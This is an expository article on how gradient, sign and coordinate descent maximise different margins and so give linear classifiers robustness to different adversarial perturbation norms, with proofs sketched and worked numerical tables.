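# How the choice of optimiser shapes adversarial robustness in linear and overparameterised neural networks

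## Adversarial perturbations, norms and the many solutions of an overparameterised model

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training so that the model fits its examples. The choice of optimiser can affect robustness, although people usually choose one for speed or stability and try to improve robustness with special training data or a special loss. A model with more weights than training examples can fit those examples perfectly in infinitely many ways. The optimiser determines which fit training produces, and the fits differ in the attacks they withstand. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact form of this connection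 for linear models.

### What the attacker may change

A binary classifier computes a number f(x) from an input x and predicts +1 or −1 from its sign. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input that flips the sign, so x and x + δ get different labels. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to see.

A change δ usually counts as "small" if its norm ‖δ‖, a measure of its size, is at most a budget ε. The attacker may use any such δ. The norm used to set this limit is called the threat norm, and three choices are common. For example, the input might be a greyscale image in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

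The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget can change a few pixels a lot, for instance by turning them from black to white.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because of the squaring, one large change adds more to the distance than many small changes with the same total, so the attacker can spread the perturbation over the picture. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, also notes that the ℓ2 distance can stay small when many pixels each change a little.

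The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart these are. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. Compare turning one pixel from black to white with shifting all 784 by 0.1:

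| Threat norm | One pixel changed by 1 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 78.4 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows the second change but not the first, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 allows the first but not the second. A claim that a classifier is robust is therefore incomplete unless it names the threat norm.

None of these norms fully measures how similar two images look to a person. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ℓ∞ norm as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future work.

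Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most a fixed ε. Since a perturbation of zero is allowed, robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. It can be low even for models trained for robustness. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, had an accuracy of 46% against an iterative ℓ∞ attack with full access to the network.

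Published robust accuracy for deep networks tends to be too high, because it is measured against the best available attacks and a stronger one may appear later. This happened with ℓ1 attacks on images. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, pointed out that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can use only the part of the ℓ1 ball inside that range. For example, a perturbation of ℓ1 norm 10 must change at least ten pixels. Earlier attacks handled this limit badly, so earlier work overestimated ℓ1 robustness. Linear classifiers avoid this problem because a formula gives the worst perturbation within a norm ball. The formula ignores the pixel range, but this only allows the attacker more perturbations, so a guarantee against the whole ball still holds for real images.

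### Linear classifiers and losses with no minimum

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds the results, giving f(x) = w·x. Many versions also add a constant b, but the theorems usually omit it because appending a fixed 1 to every input turns b into one more weight. The training set has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with d coordinates, and labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1. The data are linearly separable if some w satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ > 0 for every i, which means that a flat boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones. An example's score, z = y w·x, is positive when the classifier is right.

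Training minimises the sum of a loss over the examples. The two relevant losses here are the exponential loss, exp(−z), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), which are nearly equal for large z. The logistic loss and its many-class version, cross-entropy, are common in deep learning, while theorists often prefer the exponential loss because it simplifies the algebra.

Both losses stay above zero at every finite score and keep falling as the score grows. On separable data, any classifier that gets every example right can therefore lower its loss by scaling up its weights, without changing any predictions. For example, if w gives an example a score of 1, the exponential loss on that example is about 0.37. Doubling the weights lowers it to 0.14, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.000045.

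Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof that no finite set of weights minimises such a loss. Let u be any separating vector, and consider how fast the total loss changes as the weights move from any point w in the direction u. Each example contributes the slope of the loss at its current score, which is negative, times yᵢ u·xᵢ, which is positive because u separates the data. Every term is negative, so a small step along u always lowers the loss, and no finite w can be a minimum or even a stationary point. The loss has a greatest lower bound of zero but does not reach it. Gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss towards zero by making the weights grow without limit.

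Since training does not converge to particular weights, we look at their direction, w/‖w‖, instead. The weights "converge in direction" when w/‖w‖ approaches a fixed vector as training goes on. Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the sign of w·x, so the limit direction fully specifies the decision rule, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*.

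How quickly the loss falls as scores grow also matters. If two examples have scores of 1 and 2 in some direction, scaling the weights up by a factor of ten raises the scores to 10 and 20. Under the exponential loss, the first example then pulls on the weights about 22,000 times as hard as the second (e¹⁰, the ratio of the two slopes). Further scaling increases the imbalance until the examples nearest the boundary determine nearly every update. With a loss that falls like 1/z, the ratio stays at 4 however large the weights become, so the easy examples continue to influence training. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that for a large family of losses that fall faster than any polynomial, gradient descent ends up in the direction that maximises the Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest example, but that it does not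 for losses with heavier tails. Results about the direction an optimiser reaches are therefore specific to exponential-type losses.

### More weights than examples

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than training examples. Modern networks normally have more, often far more, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats their good performance on new data as a puzzle.

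Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known demonstration of how much freedom the extra weights allow, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, about 33 weights per image. With the true labels, and without explicit regularisers such as weight decay, it fitted the training set perfectly and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same network again reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

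Ordinary training can fit random labels, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* treats as evidence against the idea that training can reach only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express. A model can also fit the true labels and still generalise badly. If the test images are added to the training set with wrong labels and the model fits everything, it will be perfect on the original training data and useless on the test data.

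To fit n training examples exactly, a linear model with d weights must satisfy w·xᵢ = yᵢ for each example, which gives n equations in d unknowns. If d is larger than n and the inputs are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for every possible labelling. Adding any vector orthogonal to all the training inputs to a solution leaves every training score unchanged. With 100 linearly independent images of 784 pixels, these vectors form a space of 684 dimensions. They can still change the model's scores on other inputs, including perturbed training images.

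Separability and overparameterisation are easy to confuse. A linear classifier only has to get the signs right, so if w classifies every training point correctly with some margin, any slight tilt of w does too. Separable data with at least two coordinates therefore have infinitely many correct directions, even when d is small. A large d helps make the data separable in the first place. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that when d is much larger than n, the training points are separable with high probability, because the exact solution of those n equations separates them.

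All of these fits can bring the training loss as close to zero as one likes, so the loss gives no reason to end at one of them rather than another. Training ends somewhere all the same. Implicit bias is the tendency of an optimiser to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data, though nothing in the loss asks for it. (Explicit regularisation, by contrast, adds a term to the loss that penalises, say, large weights.)

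A linear classifier with two weights and a single training point, x = (2, 1) with label +1, shows how the choice of optimiser affects the solution. Any w with 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 classifies the point correctly, and these weights cover half of all directions in the plane. The gradient of the exponential loss is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves only along (2, 1), although (1, 0) and (1, 1) would also fit the point. A method that changed only the weight with the largest gradient would move along (1, 0).

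Researchers have studied implicit bias mostly to explain why overparameterised models do well on new data, and Vardi (2022) presents it this way in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. The question is still current, and Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes the algorithm's implicit preference in one of its four organising questions. Models that fit the training data perfectly can also differ in robustness, which researchers have mostly pursued more directly than through implicit bias.

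### Adversarial training and its price

That route is adversarial training: attack the model while it learns, and train it on the attacked examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem. In the notation above, with a finite training set, it reads

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation of each example within the budget. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. For deep networks the inner problem has no closed-form solution, so the standard approach is projected gradient descent. With an ℓ∞ budget, it moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it exceeds it, and repeats. Theorists call the whole procedure robust empirical risk minimisation.

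The first drawback of adversarial training is its extra computation. Each weight update requires new attacks, so with ten-step attacks it takes roughly eleven gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

The second drawback is that someone must choose ε and the threat norm before training starts. Faghri and colleagues consider the two extremes of ε. At ε = 0, the problem is ordinary training. When ε is very large, every input lies within reach of every training point, so the best available classifier ignores its input and always predicts the more common label. Useful values lie in between, where a larger ε tends to raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy, and nobody knows in advance how much robustness the data allow without losing clean accuracy. An older formulation from robust optimisation maximises ε instead of fixing it in advance, and its solution is called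 the maximally robust classifier.

People accept both drawbacks because adversarial training works better than the alternatives. Faghri and colleagues call it the state of the art for deep networks and warn that the robustness of alternatives is more likely to be spurious. However, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) report in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that progress on the benchmarks had stagnated, and that robust error on test data typically starts to rise again during training while robust error on the training data is still falling.

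The single point (2, 1) suggests that a model may gain some robustness without being attacked during training. Compare two weight vectors that fit this point perfectly. With w = (1, 0) the score is 2, and an attacker has to lower the first coordinate by 2 to reach the boundary, whichever threat norm applies. With w = (1, 1) the score is 3. An ℓ1 attacker now needs a perturbation of size 3, but an ℓ∞ attacker needs only 1.5 because it can lower both coordinates at once. The second fit is therefore harder to break in ℓ1 and easier to break in ℓ∞, although the two have the same clean accuracy. The remaining question, for separable data and an exponential-type loss, is which perfect fit each optimiser reaches and which attacks that fit resists.

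## Why a linear classifier's robustness is a margin in the dual norm

The formula for the worst perturbation of a linear classifier measures the weights in a norm that is paired with the threat norm.

### The worst perturbation

Adding δ to an input x changes its score from y w·x to y w·x + y w·δ. The extra term does not depend on x, so the attacker's problem is the same at every example with the same label: make y w·δ as negative as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The solution involves the dual norm of w, which is the largest inner product that w has with any vector of size at most 1 in the threat norm:

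‖w‖* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of w·δ.

The attacker can take the vector that achieves this maximum, stretch it by ε and point it against the label. The lowest score within reach is therefore

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y w·(x + δ) = y w·x − ε‖w‖*.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker's best perturbation under each budget shows why the dual norm of w measures the damage. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move every coordinate by ε, so it moves each one against the sign of its weight, and the damage adds up over all the weights. With an ℓ1 budget, moving one coordinate leaves less for the others, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight in absolute value. With an ℓ2 budget, the most damaging direction is directly opposite to w.

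| Threat norm | Worst perturbation | Fall in the score | Fall for w = (3, −4), ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −yε·sign(wⱼ) on the coordinate j with the largest weight, 0 elsewhere | ε‖w‖∞ | 4 |
| ℓ2 | −yε·w/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | −yε·sign(w), on every coordinate | ε‖w‖₁ | 7 |

The differences grow with the number of coordinates. For an image of 784 pixels and a classifier whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, a perturbation with a budget of 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.001 in ℓ1, 0.028 in ℓ2 and 0.784 in ℓ∞.

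A correctly classified example keeps its label as long as ε‖w‖* is smaller than its score. Its distance from the boundary, measured in the threat norm, is therefore its score divided by ‖w‖*. The robust radius of the classifier is the smallest of these distances:

ρ(w) = min over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖*.

This is the margin of w, with the dual of the threat norm as the weight norm. (At ε = ρ(w) exactly, the nearest example lands on the boundary with a score of zero. The theorems ignore this tie.)

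### Three forms of one problem

A maximally robust classifier has the largest ρ(w) that any linear classifier can reach on the training set. Call that largest radius R. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski showed in their book *Robust Optimization* (2009) that finding such a classifier amounts to solving either of two other problems, and Faghri and colleagues give a proof for general norms. On separable data, these problems have the same solutions, apart from the scale of w:

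1. Maximal robustness: find the w that allows the largest ε such that yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δ) > 0 for every example and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. Maximum margin: find the w with ‖w‖* ≤ 1 that makes the smallest score, min over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ, as large as possible.
3. Minimum norm: find the w with the smallest ‖w‖* such that yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example.

We can turn the first problem into the second by considering only the worst δ, because a condition on every δ holds if it holds for that one. The condition then becomes yᵢ w·xᵢ > ε‖w‖*. Since the data are separable, w is not zero, so we can divide by ‖w‖* and find that the largest ε is the ratio ρ(w). Rescaling w by a positive number does not change this ratio, so we can set ‖w‖* to 1 and maximise only the smallest score.

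In the third problem, we rescale w so that its smallest score is 1, instead of fixing its norm at 1. This also requires separable data, because no positive rescaling turns a negative score into 1. The ratio is then 1/‖w‖*, so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖*.

The minimum-norm form is the easiest to compute with because it contains neither ε nor δ. It is a convex problem, which becomes a quadratic program when the threat norm is ℓ2 (after squaring the norm) and a linear program when it is ℓ1 or ℓ∞. The equivalence also makes any theorem about optimisers and margins a theorem about robustness, even if researchers proved it without considering attacks.

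The earlier training point (2, 1) shows how the best weights change with the threat norm. Each entry is the score divided by the relevant dual norm:

| Weights | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| (1, 1) | **3** | 2.12 | 1.5 |

The bold entries are the best values any weights can achieve, because an attacker can always move the point to the origin, where every classifier of the form w·x has a score of zero. This is a distance of 3 in ℓ1, 2.24 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞.

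A maximally robust classifier need not be unique. If the point is instead (1, 1), the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all have an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the maximum. They differ in robustness to ℓ1 attacks, with a radius of 1 for the first two and 2 for the third. Ties for the maximum radius cannot occur in ℓ2, where the minimum-norm solution is always unique.

The attacker cannot change the constant b, so the equivalence uses the norm of w alone. The usual way to handle b is to append a 1 to the input and treat b as its weight. The minimum-norm problem then penalises b as well, as if the attacker could also change the appended 1, and its solution can differ from that of the problem that penalises only w.

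Papers differ in how they name these margins. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, and Tsilivis and colleagues name a margin by the threat norm, so their "ℓ∞-margin" divides by ‖w‖₁. The literature on support vector machines (SVMs), which are large-margin linear classifiers, tends to use the weight norm. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) pairs the 1-norm SVM with ℓ∞ perturbations, the infinity-norm SVM with ℓ1 perturbations and the standard SVM with ℓ2. These pairings match the table of worst perturbations, but a reader who takes "infinity-norm" to mean the attack will wrongly pair that SVM with ℓ∞ perturbations.

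### Fixing ε instead of maximising it

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation in adversarial training has the closed form above, so under the exponential loss the whole min-max problem becomes

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ε‖w‖*).

Li and colleagues proved that the behaviour of this problem changes at ε = R. A maximally robust w with ‖w‖* = 1 gives every example a score of at least R. Scaling it by α > 0 makes each term of the loss at most exp(−α(R − ε)). When ε is below R, this bound goes to zero as α grows, so the loss can get as close to zero as one likes but has no finite minimiser, as in ordinary training on separable data.

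The same argument works for any classifier with a radius above ε, so a low loss does not single out the most robust one. Which of these classifiers training reaches also depends on the optimiser. For gradient descent, Li and colleagues guarantee a radius of at least ε, and this bound approaches R as ε does.

Now suppose ε is greater than R. For any weights, at least one example scores at most R‖w‖*. Its term in the sum is at least exp((ε − R)‖w‖*), so large weights raise the loss and the minimum lies at finite weights. Li and colleagues show that these weights also minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖*. No classifier can resist every attack at this ε, so the solution is a compromise between examples.

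Minimising the average loss can settle that compromise by leaving an example misclassified. Faghri and colleagues show this by comparing a model that classifies every attacked example correctly, but with low scores, to one that gets a single example wrong and has high scores on the rest. Suppose there are 100 examples and the loss is exponential. If the first model has a score of 0.1 on every attacked example, its losses add up to 90.5. If the second has a score of 3 on 99 of them, those losses add up to only 4.9, so its average loss is lower even if its score on the last example is −4.4.

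If ε were below R, a linear classifier could avoid this comparison by scaling up its weights, which would raise all its positive scores. It cannot do this when ε is above R, and a small dataset shows the result. The dataset has 50 examples with label +1 at (1, 0), 49 with label −1 at (−1, 0), and one with label +1 at (−1, 1). The threat norm is ℓ2, and the classifier has no constant term. The maximally robust weights point along (1, 2). They give all 100 examples a score of 1 and have a radius of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

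At ε = 0.5, which is only slightly too large, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives weights of about (3.0, 2.25). The 99 examples have a score of 3.0, but the last one has a score of −0.75, so the classifier misclassifies it even without an attack. The adversarial losses add up to about 46, compared with at least 100 along (1, 2), however large the weights. At ε = 0.1, the weights (1, 1.2) have a radius of only 0.13, but this still exceeds ε, so scaling them up drives the loss to zero.

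Whether giving up the last example is a mistake depends on what the classifier is for. Faghri and colleagues take the security view, in which a single wrong prediction is a vulnerability. But the maximally robust classifier depends heavily on its nearest examples. Without the last example, R in this dataset would be 1 instead of 0.45. If that example were mislabelled, the error would have reduced the radius by more than half, and a method that ignored the example would be the better choice.

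Faghri and colleagues tested the role of ε on synthetic linear data. They drew inputs with 100 coordinates from a standard normal distribution, labelled them with a randomly chosen linear classifier, and varied the number of examples so that the ratio of coordinates to examples ran from 1 to 32. For comparison, they computed the maximally robust classifier by solving the minimum-norm problem with a convex solver. They then trained against ℓ∞ attacks at a range of ε, and adversarial training found the maximally robust classifier only when ε was maximal. With the maximal ε, it also reached the solver's solution for ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

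This test favours adversarial training, as Faghri and colleagues acknowledge, because they supplied the value of ε that a user would have to find by training several models. For linear classifiers, a user can find it with less computation. Solving the convex problem gives R directly, and Tsilivis and colleagues obtained the largest ℓ∞ radius for their own experiments by running coordinate descent on clean data. Faghri and colleagues were checking a theorem on small, clean problems where the worst attack is known exactly, so their result provides little evidence about deep networks. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, though, they found that networks were most robust at a given test ε when trained with the same ε.

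### What the equivalence leaves out

The equivalence needs separable data. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, no positive ε satisfies the first problem, and the third has no solution. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a related result that does not need separability. An SVM minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), summed over the examples, plus a penalty λ‖w‖. This is the same as minimising the worst-case hinge loss against an attacker who divides a total budget of λ, again measured in the dual norm, among all the examples. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) gives the formula.

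When the data are not separable, some example always has a score below 1, where the hinge loss rises by one unit for each unit the score falls. The attacker can use the whole budget on that example and raise the loss by λ‖w‖. Dividing the budget among examples cannot raise the loss by more, so the penalty equals the largest increase the attacker can cause.

A shared budget is a weaker threat than the usual one, in which the attacker may change each of the n examples by up to ε, for a total of nε. Faghri and colleagues also formulated a version with a separate budget for each example, which looks for the largest ε that keeps the average worst-case loss below a chosen limit. In this version, the term ε‖w‖* is inside each hinge, which makes the problem harder to solve. Choosing the limit also brings back the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that maximising ε was meant to avoid.

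R also describes only the training points. At a new input x, a perturbation smaller than |w·x|/‖w‖* still cannot change the prediction, but the prediction may be wrong, and x may lie closer to the boundary than the training points do. Ruling out either possibility requires assumptions about the distribution the data come from.

A large radius in one threat norm does not guarantee a large radius in another. With d coordinates, ‖w‖₁ lies between ‖w‖₂ and √d·‖w‖₂, so a classifier's ℓ∞ radius lies between its ℓ2 radius divided by √d and its ℓ2 radius. For 784 pixels, the two radii are equal if all the weight is on one pixel, and they differ by a factor of √784 = 28 if all the weights have the same magnitude. A classifier with the best possible ℓ2 radius may therefore be far from the best against ℓ∞ attacks, even though it fits every training example.

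## Gradient, sign and coordinate descent: which attack each one resists

The most robust linear classifier for a given threat norm has the largest margin in the dual norm. A convex solver can find this classifier, but some simple optimisers also find it by minimising the training loss on clean data. Gradient descent, sign gradient descent and coordinate descent each maximise a different margin, so they produce classifiers that resist different attacks.

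### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Let L(w) be the training loss and ∇L(w) its gradient, the list of slopes of the loss in each weight. A small step v changes the loss by about ∇L(w)·v. A longer step in a good direction lowers the loss more, so "the best step" only has a meaning once we decide how to measure length. Steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ chooses the v that minimises

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖²

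and then adds ηv to the weights, where η is the step size.

To find v, write it as su, where s is its length and u has norm 1. The best u makes ∇L·u as negative as possible. This is the attacker's problem again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the lowest value is −‖∇L‖*. That leaves −s‖∇L‖* + ½s², which is smallest at s = ‖∇L‖*. Each norm then gives a familiar method:

| Norm of the step | Method | Step v | Step if ∇L = (−3, −4) |
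|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Gradient descent | −∇L | (3, 4) |
| ℓ∞ | Sign gradient descent | −‖∇L‖₁·sign(∇L) | (7, 7) |
| ℓ1 | Coordinate descent | −(∇L)ⱼ on the coordinate j with the largest slope, 0 elsewhere | (0, 4) |

As with the attacker's budgets, an ℓ∞ limit lets every weight move by the full amount, while an ℓ1 limit puts the whole step on one weight. If several weights tie for the steepest slope, coordinate descent may move any one of them or split the step among them.

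In practice, people usually drop the factor ‖∇L‖₁ from sign descent and move every weight by a fixed amount. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) describes this version as normalised steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm. Each step has the same direction but a different length, which affects both the speed and the proof.

### The margin that steepest descent maximises

Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier can reach on the training set when we measure the weights in the norm ‖·‖:

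γ = max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of min over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in the same norm reaches this margin. For separable data, the exponential loss and any starting weights, they showed that

min over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖ → γ

as training continues. The step sizes must stay below a fixed constant and also below 1/(B²L(w)), where B is the largest dual norm of any training input. (The printed theorem takes the larger of these two bounds, but its proof needs both.) If only one direction has the margin γ, the weights converge to that direction.

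The proof compares the growth rate of the scores with that of the weights. Let G denote ‖∇L(w)‖*, the fastest rate at which any direction of norm 1 can lower the loss.

1. G is at least γL. Some weight vector u of norm 1 has the margin γ, so moving along u raises every score at a rate of at least γ. The slope of the exponential loss has the same size as the loss itself, so the total loss falls at a rate of at least γL, and the steepest direction does at least as well.
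2. A step of size η lowers the loss by about ηG², apart from an error due to curvature. This multiplies the loss by at most exp(−ηG²/L + ½η²B²G²).
3. No single example's loss exceeds the total, so the smallest score is at least −log L. Adding up the steps, and using G ≥ γL, the smallest score is at least γS − C, where S is the sum of ηG over all steps. The curvature errors add up to a finite amount, so C stays bounded.
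4. Each step has length ηG, so the norm of the weights is at most ‖w₀‖ + S, where w₀ is the starting point.

The margin is therefore at least (γS − C)/(‖w₀‖ + S). The weights must grow without limit to drive the loss to zero, so S goes to infinity, and C and ‖w₀‖ become negligible. The bound approaches γ, which no classifier's margin can exceed.

The optimiser's own norm appears in the margin because step 4 measures the growth of the weights in the norm that limits each update, and, by step 1, the optimiser gains at least γ units of score for each unit of that growth.

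The ℓ1 case was known before the general theorem. Coordinate descent on the exponential loss is a form of AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers by adjusting the weight of one at a time. Gunasekar and colleagues extended Telgarsky's 2013 proof for boosting, which also covered the logistic loss. They limit the step size in their theorem because, if coordinate descent takes whichever step lowers the loss most along the chosen coordinate, the steps can become infinitely long and the weights can end up in a direction that does not have the largest margin.

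### From the optimiser to the attack

Combining this theorem with the link between margins and robustness, Faghri and colleagues concluded that:

- sign gradient descent (ℓ∞ steps) is maximally robust to ℓ1 attacks;
- gradient descent (ℓ2 steps) is maximally robust to ℓ2 attacks;
- coordinate descent (ℓ1 steps) is maximally robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

The corollary shows that the weights converge in direction to a maximally robust classifier. When several classifiers tie for the largest radius, the theorem guarantees only that the radius converges to the maximum. The direction may depend on the starting point or keep moving among the tied classifiers. The ℓ2 case has no ties, so gradient descent always converges to a single direction.

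Unlike adversarial training, this approach needs no attacks during training and no choice of ε, but the user must still know the threat norm to choose the optimiser.

Sign descent does not protect a linear classifier against the ℓ∞ attack, even though the worst ℓ∞ perturbation also uses signs. The damage from that attack is ε‖w‖₁, so a classifier can limit it only by keeping ‖w‖₁ small relative to its scores. Sign descent keeps the largest weight small but does not limit ‖w‖₁. It tends to make many weights equally large, which is the worst case for ‖w‖₁ at a given largest weight. Both procedures use signs because both take the largest possible step in an ℓ∞ ball, but the attack changes the input and the optimiser changes the weights.

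Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, always the one that lowers the loss fastest. Changing a weight by s adds at most s to ‖w‖₁. The resulting classifier often relies on few coordinates. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate at once, but gains nothing from changing those with zero weight.

The names of these margins can also mislead, because papers use "ℓ1 margin" for different things. Gunasekar and colleagues say that coordinate descent maximises the ℓ1 margin, naming it after the weight norm. *Flavors of Margin* names margins after the threat norm instead, so its "ℓ1 margin" is the one that sign descent maximises. It also reports that Adam, a popular adaptive optimiser, shares sign descent's bias in linear models when its small stability constant is left out.

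### A worked example

Take a single training point (3, 4) with label +1, no constant term, and weights that start at zero. The gradient of the exponential loss is always a negative multiple of (3, 4), so each method keeps moving in the direction of its first step. Sign descent moves along (1, 1), gradient descent along (3, 4) and coordinate descent along (0, 1). Each radius is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights:

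| Optimiser | Direction | Score | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 7 | **7** | 4.95 | 3.5 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 4) | 25 | 6.25 | **5** | 3.57 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Each optimiser is best against the attack matched to it. The bold values are the best possible, since they equal the distances from (3, 4) to the origin.

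Most of the differences are modest. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, gradient descent gives a radius about a tenth smaller than the best. With only two coordinates, no two of these norms can differ by more than a factor of two.

In higher dimensions, the choice matters much more. Suppose that the training point has one coordinate equal to 1 and a hundred equal to 0.1. Sign descent gives all 101 weights the same size, gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the point, and coordinate descent uses only the large coordinate:

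| Optimiser | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | **11** | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradient descent | 2 | **1.41** | 0.18 |
| Coordinate descent | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Against ℓ∞ attacks, coordinate descent now has over five times the radius of gradient descent and about nine times that of sign descent. Under gradient descent, the hundred small coordinates supply half of the score but account for ten elevenths of ‖w‖₁, and therefore of the damage an ℓ∞ attacker can do. The order reverses for ℓ1 attacks. An attacker can defeat coordinate descent by changing the large coordinate by 1, but needs a total change of 11 to defeat sign descent because its score is spread so widely.

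The gap grows as we add coordinates. With ten thousand small coordinates of 0.01, the ℓ∞ radius is still 1 for coordinate descent but falls to 0.02 for gradient descent and 0.01 for sign descent. All three classifiers fit the training point perfectly, so this difference in robustness would not show up in clean training accuracy.

### The synthetic comparison

Faghri and colleagues tested the correspondence on the same random linear data they used for adversarial training, again with d/n ratios from 1 to 32. They trained each model for 10,000 steps and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They tuned every method's settings, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 50, and gave gradient descent a line search, which chooses the step size at each update.

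To measure robustness, they attacked each trained model over a range of ε and recorded the largest ε at which every training point kept its correct label. They also computed the margins directly and compared them with the solution from a convex solver.

The results followed the theory. Coordinate descent reached the largest radius against ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent against ℓ2 and sign descent against ℓ1. The gaps between methods grew as d/n increased. With fewer examples, more directions fit the data, so the optimisers have more room to disagree. (The text that describes these results once credits coordinate descent with the largest ℓ2 radius. This must be a slip, because their corollary assigns that radius to gradient descent.)

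We can estimate the size of the gap in the extreme case of a single example. A Gaussian vector with 100 coordinates typically has an ℓ1 norm of about 80, an ℓ2 norm of about 10 and a largest coordinate of about 2.7. If training starts from zero, the ℓ∞ radius would be about 2.7 for coordinate descent, 1.25 for gradient descent and 0.8 for sign descent.

Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the convex solver. Faghri and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of steps and report that coordinate descent converged to its solution more slowly than gradient descent did to its own.

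Like the test of adversarial training, this experiment checks a theorem on data that satisfy its assumptions. Three seeds are enough to show the pattern, but we can infer little from them about how large the gaps would be on real data, where the coordinates are correlated and differ in scale.

### How long convergence takes

The theorem describes the limit of endless training, and gradient descent approaches that limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps with a fixed step size, the weights are

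w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the minimum-norm solution for ℓ2, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Suppose the weights are already gŵ for some number g. The nearest examples then have a score of g, so the gradient is proportional to exp(−g). As g grows, the steps shrink exponentially, and g can only grow like log t.

The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so we have to square the number of steps to halve that error. The gap between the current margin and the largest possible margin also shrinks like 1/log t in general.

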